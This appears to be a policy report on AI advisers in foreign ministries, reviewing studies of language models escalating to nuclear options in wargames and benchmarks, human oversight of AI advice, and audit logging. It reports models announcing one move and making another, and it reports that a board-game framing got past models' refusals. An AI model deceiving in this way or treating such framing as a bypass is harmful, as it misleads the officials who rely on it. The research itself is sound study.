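| 1 return to the start | 0 | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 11 non-nuclear moves | 3 to 100 | A formal protest; sanctions; all-out conventional war |
| 4 nuclear threats and displays | 125 to 350 | Moving nuclear weapons forward; a test explosion |
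| 5 nuclear strikes and graver threats | 450 to 950 | A strike on a military target (450); a threat to destroy cities (850) |
| 1 all-out nuclear war | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

At least one side made a nuclear threat or display in every game. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side chose an option valued at 450 or higher. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration in 40 turns. Payne describes the other 20 games as cases of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes with smaller weapons. That count may be too high, because the options valued at 850 and 950 are threats rather than strikes.

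Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, on turn 4 of a scenario in which each side was told that the other was about to attack. GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two, but Payne gives conflicting accounts of how. In his main text, he attributes both cases to a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally raising a nuclear-level move by up to three steps on the escalation scale. In several footnotes, he says that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. The rule could have produced both outcomes, since the moves he says GPT-5.2 chose, 725 and 950, are three steps and one step below all-out war, which is 1000 on the scale.

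No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was the return to the start, which made up about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side step back. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude's median stayed at about 850, but it won all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one.

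The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because Payne used different scenarios for the two sets of games. One of the deadline scenarios warned that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and another told leaders that defeat would mean their imprisonment or execution. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of time and story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

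Payne also reports deception. Claude and GPT-5.2 made roughly the move they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was reliable at low levels, but when it chose a move between 200 and 500, it went beyond its announcement in 70% of cases. In one game it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but threatened the other side's cities instead.

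Payne calls this spontaneous, which seems too strong. The game required an announcement and a separate move on every turn, and the briefing for one of the two leaders described him as cunning and unpredictable. Payne also says in the appendix that neither side saw the other's announcement until the following turn. If so, a false announcement couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it described, although it could affect how much the opponent trusted later announcements.

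The models were fairly good at predicting each other. On a 1,095-point ladder, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The worst errors came at the most dangerous moments. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would only mobilise conventional forces. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

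Hua and colleagues found that better predictions went along with better deals, so the accuracy of a tool's predictions matters when it gives advice. A tool could predict a rival's moves correctly for weeks, gain a minister's trust, and then fail when the rival's situation changed.

### The same crisis, different advice

Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, found that models' decisions in a simulated military crisis changed when someone reworded the prompt or ran it again. This matters because a minister would expect an adviser to give the same advice when asked the same question twice.

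Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, then measured this in a much larger study. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them crises. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

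All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of questions and Gemini on 13%. Two officials who typed the same question into the same tool could therefore bring their minister very different advice.

The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, and they shuffled the order of the options each time. A ministry could reduce the randomness, but a tool that always gives the same answer could still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers.

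ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Almost all the nuclear options the models chose were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising. The average was 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states.

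Results from an earlier CSIS benchmark suggested the opposite. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Varying the countries in these scenarios produced 66,473 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the least likely to recommend force, while Qwen2 72B and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were the most likely. In scenarios with two options, Qwen2, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

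The researchers repeated the analysis using only the scenarios that suited all five countries, and the results barely changed. Both benchmarks could be right, since they tested different models, and one measured willingness to use any kind of force while the other measured willingness to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Either way, a ministry can't assume that a model that gave one government cautious advice will be as cautious when advising another.

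Such differences can reflect a country's real strategy rather than bias. Pakistan's strategy, for example, includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of the nuclear benchmark's answers written for China, a quarter cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model may be repeating a government's declared position when the minister wants to know whether to depart from it.

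Pressure in the wording affected the models' choices less than the country did. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made DeepSeek choose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change.

Even the language of the question can change the answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise Alpha, an invented country competing with Beta for a mineral. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them would destroy Beta and win the game at once, with no possible retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Each model made only the final move, 30 times for each scenario and language. These are some of the results:

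| Share of runs ending in a launch | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alpha winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

Both models were more cautious in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but Gemini launched every time in French and Portuguese. A French ministry that relied on tests in English would have misjudged how its tool behaves. Language had no such effect on five other models, including GPT-5.2, and most of them launched in nearly every run.

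To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The same English prompt with no instruction about reasoning had led to a launch in 40% of runs, so telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

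Claude often mentioned the moral consequences or the lives at stake when it reasoned in Japanese, although the prompt mentioned neither. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where it used such words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of the bombings. This is plausible but unproven. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may also have contributed.

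### How much the tests themselves explain

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Answer one question about a crisis, with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Play a game of up to 40 turns against another model | Level 450 or higher in 64% of games |
| Make the last move of a game in which a launch wins at no cost | A launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

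Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the number of turns. A 2% risk on each of 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games, gives a risk of about 28% over a whole game if the turns are independent. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the situations the model faced, and the rules of the games are an obvious candidate.

In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher level of escalation gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won outright. A concession therefore lost more territory than staying at the same level, and no concession short of surrender could settle the dispute. The scenarios also included warnings that leaders who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. Under those rules, refusing to concede was partly just competent play. In real crises, concessions can end the dispute. The secret promise to remove American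 missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

Touchent's rules went further, since a launch was always the safest way to win and the prompt told the model that its leaders expected a win. He presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing removed that safeguard, and officials might do the same, perhaps without meaning to, by describing a real crisis as an exercise after the tool had refused to help.

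However, game framing can't explain everything. Rivera and colleagues never told their models that the scenario was a simulation, and said that the models' actions would have real consequences. The nuclear benchmark asked for recommendations to real countries rather than moves in a game, and the models still chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The effect of abstraction is also not limited to language models. A 2021 study by Emery, which Rivera and colleagues cite, found that older wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery thought players might not feel the weight of their decisions in an abstract game.

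Forced choices are another possible cause. In one scenario in the 2025 CSIS benchmark, a country has rejected an old border treaty. The model must recommend either accepting the treaty as final or sending troops to occupy the area. It cannot recommend asking a court or a third country to settle the matter.

The nuclear benchmark tested this by repeating a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. In the crisis scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers (19%). Across all the scenarios, they chose it 40 times and proposed something else, usually a combination of the listed options or one of them with conditions attached. In 28 of the 40 cases, at least one of two expert readers matched the proposal to the answer the model usually gave. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful.

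The fixed options probably make the models look a little more forceful than they are, but they don't account for most of the forcefulness. The options had a larger effect on arms control answers. In 14 of 24 of these, models rejected the listed options and proposed cooperating on conditions instead. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time in the main test, and some of those refusals may have been attempts to bargain.

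The experiments also left out the staff work that surrounds a real decision. In Rivera's simulations, Payne's games and both CSIS benchmarks, one model made the whole decision for a country, with no lawyer to rule out illegal options and no ambassador to explain what the other side meant. Accidental escalation occurred in 86% of Payne's games, and the opponent saw only a more violent move, with no sign that it was an accident. Real governments can sometimes call each other to explain. But communication alone does not reliably prevent escalation, since Rivera's countries escalated even though they could send each other private messages.

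Researchers could measure the effect of staff work directly by running the same crises with and without a second adviser, human or machine, whose only job is to object to the first adviser's recommendation.

### Whether escalation is a mistake

All these studies count forceful choices, but a forceful choice can be good advice. In Slunkin's blockade, sending a warship to escort the supply ship would be an escalation, but doing nothing might encourage Beijing to blockade the next shoal. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it would hold back, and they took territory until it lost. Similarly, in the bargaining model, an offer with some risk of war can have the highest expected value.

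The nuclear benchmark has no answer key because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, experts would disagree about many of the scenarios. They also did not collect experts' answers, so a nuclear-option rate of 23% might be far above what experienced officials would recommend, or close to it.

Some results are hard to defend on any view. When Alpha was already winning, it could have guaranteed victory by matching Beta's strongest conventional move. GPT-5.2 still launched in at least 93% of runs in every language, destroying a country when Alpha didn't need to do so to win. And when a model given identical facts recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, one recommendation must be worse unless the two are equally good, and a minister who has seen only one can't know whether it is the worse one.

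### What has reduced it

Switching Claude Sonnet to Japanese reduced launches more than any other change in these experiments. With Alpha already winning, it launched in 93% of runs when both the prompt and the reasoning were in English, and in 7% when both were in Japanese. No ministry should rely on this effect, because the models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese, and Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes held back in English, was no more cautious in Japanese. Officials would also need to read the model's reasoning, and few outside Japan can read Japanese.

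Offering a middle option helped reduce recommendations of forceful action in the 2025 CSIS benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly switched to threatening force when that was also an option. In the intervention scenarios, every model became less likely to recommend a major intervention once a smaller one was available, but most also became less likely to recommend staying out.

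An easier measure would be for a ministry to ask officials to describe a crisis in neutral wording, since alarming sentences made three of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark more willing to choose nuclear options. The benefit would be limited, because in a real crisis the adviser may need information about the threat to the state.

Developers' safety training may also help. Payne suspects it explains why GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and tended to limit even nuclear strikes to military targets, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. If he is right, the training raised the model's threshold for escalation but did not rule escalation out.

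A ministry could also ask each question many times, changing the order of the options, and show the minister how often the tool gave each answer. The minister would then know if the tool had recommended threatening Beijing in only three runs out of ten, although this would not make the tool less forceful.

### How few tests there are

Pozniak and Sania tried to count the existing evaluations of AI on foreign policy or a close substitute. They screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, from research on AI and its governance published between 2018 and April 2026, and found only 12 such papers. Seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*. The other five dealt with real statecraft, and they include the studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues.

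The share, about 0.015%, is not very informative, because most papers on AI have nothing to do with governments. The number 12 is more informative, but it is too low. The list leaves out the 2025 CSIS benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in the same paper, and Payne's study, which also appeared within their period. They acknowledge that governments and companies may have run secret tests too. Even three or four times that number would be very small for software that ministries already use.

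The tests also focus disproportionately on nuclear war, which is the gravest danger but not what foreign ministries usually deal with. They provide less evidence about whether a model would recommend a protest, a sanction or a quiet telephone call after a clash between fishing boats. Most of the tests were in English, and Payne's conclusions are based on 21 games.

Payne warned that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested, and they have. A ministry's tool will also have its own instructions and documents, which could make it more cautious or more forceful than the model alone. A minister can learn much about her own tool only from tests of that tool in her ministry's working language, with experienced diplomats answering the same questions for comparison. Her staff would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

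## Do human reviewers catch bad advice?

A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next will do less harm if someone catches the bad recommendation before a minister acts on it. Governments that use these tools promise that a person will decide, so preventing that harm depends largely on how well that person can judge the advice.

Suppose Norland's software advises it to demand that Sudland leave the disputed bridge, and cites a clause of the 1994 border protocol that doesn't require Sudland to leave. A desk officer who opens the protocol will see the mistake. If she has ten minutes and only the software's summary, she probably won't. If the minister has already endorsed the idea to the cabinet, the officer may notice the mistake and keep quiet. A useful review therefore requires time, information that doesn't come from the software, and the freedom to reject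 its advice.

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In 2003, faulty automatic identification by the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that established practice favoured the automated settings. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

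### How a careful review can gain almost nothing

Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 15% of cases. The reviewer catches 30% of its errors and puts them right, but she also overturns 5% of its sound advice and replaces it with something worse. Of 1,000 recommendations, 150 are bad, and she misses 105 of them. She also spoils about 42 of the 850 sound ones. In general:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

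Suppose a tool gives bad advice 15% of the time, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its sound advice. The error rate after review is 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 14.75%, so her review lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound advice overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15% |
| As above | 30% | 5% | 14.75% |
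| Never overturns sound advice | 30% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Catches twice as many errors | 60% | 5% | 10.25% |
| Doubts everything twice as much | 60% | 10% | 14.5% |

The catch rate has to improve, because a reviewer who misses 70% of the errors can't get the final error rate below 10.5%, even if she never overturns sound advice. Telling her to be more suspicious won't help if she then rejects more of everything, because each extra percentage point of sound advice she overturns cancels out almost six points of improvement in her catch rate. She needs a better way to tell good advice from bad, such as access to the original documents.

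A more accurate tool makes her task harder. If the tool errs in only 5% of cases and she still catches bad advice and overrides good advice at the same rates, the final error rate is 8.25%, so her review makes the advice worse. Her catch rate may also fall, since Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

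This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. If following bad advice could start a war and rejecting sound advice only delays a meeting, the reviewer in the first example is worth having. In a crisis, though, rejecting sound advice can be just as dangerous, for instance when the software has correctly recommended a concession.

### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

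Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on how they use machine advice. Participants had to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

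In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst. They could accept or ignore it. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

How often people switched their answer after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, while those who know more also understand its limits.

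The evidence for this is weaker than the curve suggests. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. Few participants were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The results for people who had done badly during practice are more useful. When switching changed whether their answer was right, it was an improvement only about half the time for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

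People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. A diplomat who knows Sudland well may likewise be harder to mislead with bad advice, but also harder to correct when they are wrong.

### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials in those rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2%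 for civilians.

The cadets therefore resisted over 90% of the wrong advice, far better than the reviewer in the invented example. They may simply have been better at recognising aircraft, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about the same as guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge they can't prove the cadets' training caused it.

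Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. These figures look too high, because only about half of the advice was correct, and both groups would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

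*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed aversion to the system rather than automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that officers approve whatever the machine recommends, but an officer who distrusts the machine in general will reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

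Other trainee officers seem to have ignored simulated AI labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee Australian officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, and asked them to shoot only if the stranger clearly had hostile intent. Some films had labels that imitated AI software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the officers' decisions. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but Dobos and colleagues suggest convincingly that the officers trusted what they could see for themselves.

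A diplomat reading a forecast of Beijing's next move has nothing comparable to look at. *From Reliability to Fit* makes a similar distinction for armed forces. An operator can, at least in principle, check whether a machine has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, but checking a language model's analysis or plan is a different problem. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people check a treaty citation than of how well they judge advice to make a threat. None of them tested diplomats, and the humanitarian negotiators in the study by Ma and colleagues compared tools but were not asked to find planted errors.

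### Advice for *Diplomacy* players

The board game *Diplomacy* is closer to negotiation. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called PHOLUS, which showed human players the moves and messages Cicero would have chosen in their position. The 41 players, some of them veterans and others new to the game, played 12 games with two to five people in each. Every turn lasted ten minutes, and the software randomly gave each player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

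| Share of advice that players accepted | Moves | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These rates may overstate how independent the players were. PHOLUS revised its advice whenever a player sent a message, so one turn could produce several suggestions. Players also borrowed ideas from suggestions they didn't formally accept. When PHOLUS suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?", for example, one player wrote a fuller version of the same question.

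Players gained the most ground when they had both move and message advice. Move advice alone had a slight positive effect, while message advice alone was associated with worse results. The effects were small, and players without advice lost about 0.05 of a supply centre per turn. Gu and colleagues estimate that advice brought novices up to the level of veterans. In the five games where novices received both kinds, only one player went out early, although three or four usually do. This result is promising, but five games is a small sample.

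A good reviewer can find a better option than the one the system suggests. One player, as Italy, had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. PHOLUS suggested answering Russia's complaint with excuses. The player instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for help and kept the city.

Gu and colleagues did not plant bad advice, so their experiment can't show how much of it players would have caught. Veterans rejected nearly all the suggested moves, but those moves came from a program that won eight of the 12 games, so the veterans may have rejected a lot of good advice. PHOLUS also made mistakes, such as recommending an attack on a country the player wanted as an ally, and the acceptance rates don't show how often players followed those recommendations.

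### Deadlines, rank and lost practice

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines an officer choosing a target when the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building, and the officer considers only that one. The same could happen to a diplomat. If she has an hour to check five options that each rely on six documents, she has two minutes per document and no time to look for other options.

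Talbert offers an argument, not experimental evidence. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and worse views of the aircraft, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Judgments made after a few seconds with a picture are also weak evidence of how diplomats would review a draft ultimatum in an hour. Researchers could give diplomats the same flawed recommendation with either an hour or a day to review it, and compare how many find the flaw.

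A reviewer who notices bad advice may not act on it because of her rank. If she overrules the software and the crisis gets worse, people will blame her. If she follows it, she can share the blame with the machine and with whoever approved its use, a temptation that Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering. Kahn and colleagues warn that a ministry can also build over-reliance into its procedures, through standing orders that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, the fault lies with senior officials rather than with the reviewer's psychology.

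There is little direct evidence on how rank affects whether reviewers challenge bad advice. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI in strategic decisions. Their trust in AI varied only a little with rank, and they trusted it more when people kept some control over it. The survey measured opinions of hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show whether a major would contradict a general who liked the software's answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments, which would test this better.

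Review may also get worse over the years as junior staff get less practice. Suppose Norland's new desk officers used to spend their first three years summarising debates in Sudland's parliament, and learned which deputies were bluffing. Now software writes the summaries. Ten years later, an officer hired after the change has to judge whether the software has misread a Sudland threat, but he has never had to read one closely. The catch rate in the arithmetic above would then fall even if the tool hadn't changed.

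Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry that people who seldom make hard ethical decisions may lose the ability to make them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. It is plausible, but the experiment by Dobos and colleagues lasted for only 12 short films and could not test it. Gu and colleagues hope that advice will instead help novices learn, but they didn't test whether the novices played better after losing access to the adviser. Such a test would give the most useful evidence to a ministry training new staff.

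The AI Negotiation Forum, an online meeting of negotiators, mediators and researchers, is studying how AI affects professional judgement and learning. Anyone can answer its current survey, which opened in October 2026, through a public link, so people with strong views about AI may be more likely to respond. The replies can show what worries practitioners, but not how common those worries are among diplomats or whether anyone's skills have declined.

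### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One safeguard is to have the reviewer write down her own answer before seeing the software's advice, so that the advice doesn't shape it. This kind of design makes people think before they rely on AI and can reduce over-reliance; Gu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in support. But everyone in both aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still changed the civilians' answers about 18% of the time in the easier rounds. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much the order helped. Writing down an answer could also make a reviewer defend it against sound advice.

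Explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to the system and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about its recommendations. Gu and colleagues note that explanations improved decisions in some other studies, but that in others people relied on explanations even when they were wrong. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people check the output independently. They found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a foreign ministry, a link to the original clause is therefore probably safer than a fluent paragraph about why the software chose it.

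Statements about reliability can mislead as well. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's assurance that its product is well tested could influence diplomats in the same way. No one has tested whether an honest estimate of doubt, such as a 30% chance that Sudland is strong, would help them catch errors.

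Assigning a colleague to argue against the software is another remedy that none of these experiments tested. The arithmetic gives some reason for caution. Suppose two people review the advice independently, each with the 30% and 5% rates from the first example. If either can overturn it, they catch 51% of the errors but also wrongly overturn almost 10% of the sound advice, and the final error rate rises to 15.6%. If both must agree to overturn it, the rate is 13.9%. A dissenter will help more if she brings new evidence that lets the minister judge who is right, and less if she gets her objections from the same language model.

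Training may explain the West Point results, but the researchers did not assign people to it at random, and cadets differ from civilians in many other ways. The curve Horowitz and Kahn found also raises the possibility that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance by giving staff confidence without much understanding. A ministry could test the effect of training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its staff, then giving everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice.

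A ministry could also use planted errors to measure its own reviewers' catch rate, provided it recorded how much sound advice they rejected. It would need plenty of planted errors, because with only 20, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 30% could easily appear to catch 15% or 45%. The method suits false citations and invented precedents, because everyone can agree afterwards that they are wrong. Planting advice to make a bad threat or concession is much harder, because experienced diplomats may disagree about whether the advice is bad.

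## Rules and procedures for oversight and accountability

Suppose Norland's minister acts on the software's misreading of the 1994 protocol and demands that Sudland leave the bridge. Sudland refuses, the two armies exchange artillery fire, and 30 villagers on Sudland's side die. The minister relied on a one-page briefing. The desk officer insists that she raised a doubt about the clause, and her superior doesn't remember it. In its contract, the vendor promised working software, not correct advice. The model wrote the recommendation, but nobody can punish a model or make it pay compensation.

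The people with the best reason to ask what went wrong, the villagers' families, have the least power to find out. The file is secret, and they can't vote in Norland. Courts in Sudland generally can't try another state for its official acts, and Norland's courts will probably decline to judge a foreign-policy decision. Pozniak and Sania compare people in this position to the customers of a monopoly, who can't hold it to account, go elsewhere or get a remedy.

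Under international law, a state is responsible for what its officials do, whatever software they consulted, so Norland can't shift its liability to the vendor. But Sudland's government has to bring the claim against Norland, and it may prefer to trade that claim away in the next settlement.

### What each safeguard would do

The simplest safeguard is to make a named person accountable for each decision. FedScoop reported that Amy Ritualo, the State Department's acting AI chief, wants employees to understand that they are responsible for the actions and outcomes when they use software agents. Naming someone is useful only if that person could check the advice and refuse it. Otherwise the ministry has simply chosen someone to blame, probably a junior official. Norland could make the minister answerable for the demand, and the desk officer only for confirming that the quoted clause matches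 the protocol.

A log shows what each person involved saw. It would need to record the question, the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, the documents it received, and every option it produced, including those an official deleted before the advice reached the minister. Ritualo also calls for the department to be able to monitor what an agent decides and why. Monitoring why is harder. A language model's written reasons may not match the calculation that produced its answer, so the documents and successive drafts are better evidence.

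Officials could alter a log after a disaster, but there is a cheap way to expose this. The software gives each entry a fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A hash function can give each log entry a fingerprint, a short string that changes completely if a single letter of the entry changes. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so anyone who rewrites Tuesday's entry changes every later fingerprint. If the ministry sends the latest fingerprint to the national audit office each night, a rewritten log won't match the office's copy, and the office learns nothing about the log's contents. The method can't detect use that was never logged, for example when the deputy director asks a public chatbot on his own phone.

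Pozniak and Sania recommend verifying the process before and during use, rather than judging the outcome, because the result of a diplomatic move is so hard to trace to one decision. An auditor can check whether the quoted clause exists, whether the software missed a report that contradicted it, and whether a caveat in the source was kept in the minister's copy. An inquiry that looks only at results will punish people who worked carefully if a war breaks out anyway, and excuse careless people who were lucky.

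Ministries already practise testing before use more than any other safeguard. The U.S. State Department expanded its trial of StateChat from 150 testers to 8,000 before general release, and the tool's security authorisation took about a year, according to IBTimes UK. MeriTalk's *State Dept. Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026) adds that the department devised new testing procedures and tailored training. The machine-compiled version of the department's playbook also lists independent evaluators and a Bureau of Diplomatic Security team that tests the system as an attacker would. These are serious precautions for an office tool, but a security authorisation shows that a system protects its data, not that it gives good advice in a crisis.

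The ministry could share some test results with outsiders without revealing secrets. AI developers often publish a system card, which describes how they tested a model and where it fails. Pozniak and Sania suggest redacted versions for foreign-policy tools. Norland's ministry might give parliament a card that names the company behind its model, the languages staff tested it in and how often it recommended force, but omits its sources and instructions.

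Pozniak and Sania also suggest audit sandboxes, closed computer environments where approved outsiders can test the real tool but can't take anything out. The outsiders could use invented crises, so the ministry wouldn't have to show them classified files, but the tool may behave differently when it has the real files. They would also restrict access to tests that expose a tool's vulnerabilities, because an adversary could use the results. That is reasonable, but a ministry that chooses its own auditors and keeps their findings secret is close to supervising itself. An auditor appointed by parliament would be more convincing.

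Protection against tampering has to cover the archive as well as the model. Sudland might publish a false history of the 1994 protocol on a website from which Norland's software collects documents. The forgery could then appear in the next briefing without anyone having broken into a system. The ministry could record where each document came from, limit who can add to the archive, and test the tool every morning with a fixed set of questions whose answers are known. At the Belfer Center's panel in India, Gabriela Ramos similarly recommended continual checks against established facts, according to Digital Watch's summary.

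Dependence on one supplier becomes harder to undo over time. StateChat uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). Pozniak and Sania warn that shared data pipelines make it difficult for a government to leave a provider. A contract can reduce this dependence by requiring the supplier to give the ministry its data and logs in a format that another company's software can read. Staff can also practise working without the tool for a day.

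A second supplier could also provide a check on the first. If each of two models misses a vital option in 10% of crises, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it in 1%. If the second product is the same model with a different name and interface, the figure stays near 10%. The ministry should therefore ask each supplier which model it uses.

### One recommendation, from request to inquiry

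Suppose Norland had adopted these measures before the night of the demand. The log might look like this:

| Time | What happened | What the log kept |
|---|---|---|
| 21:10 | The desk officer asked how to respond to Sudland's troops at the bridge | Her name, her question and the model version |
| 21:12 | The software retrieved six documents, including the 1994 protocol | The text and origin of all six |
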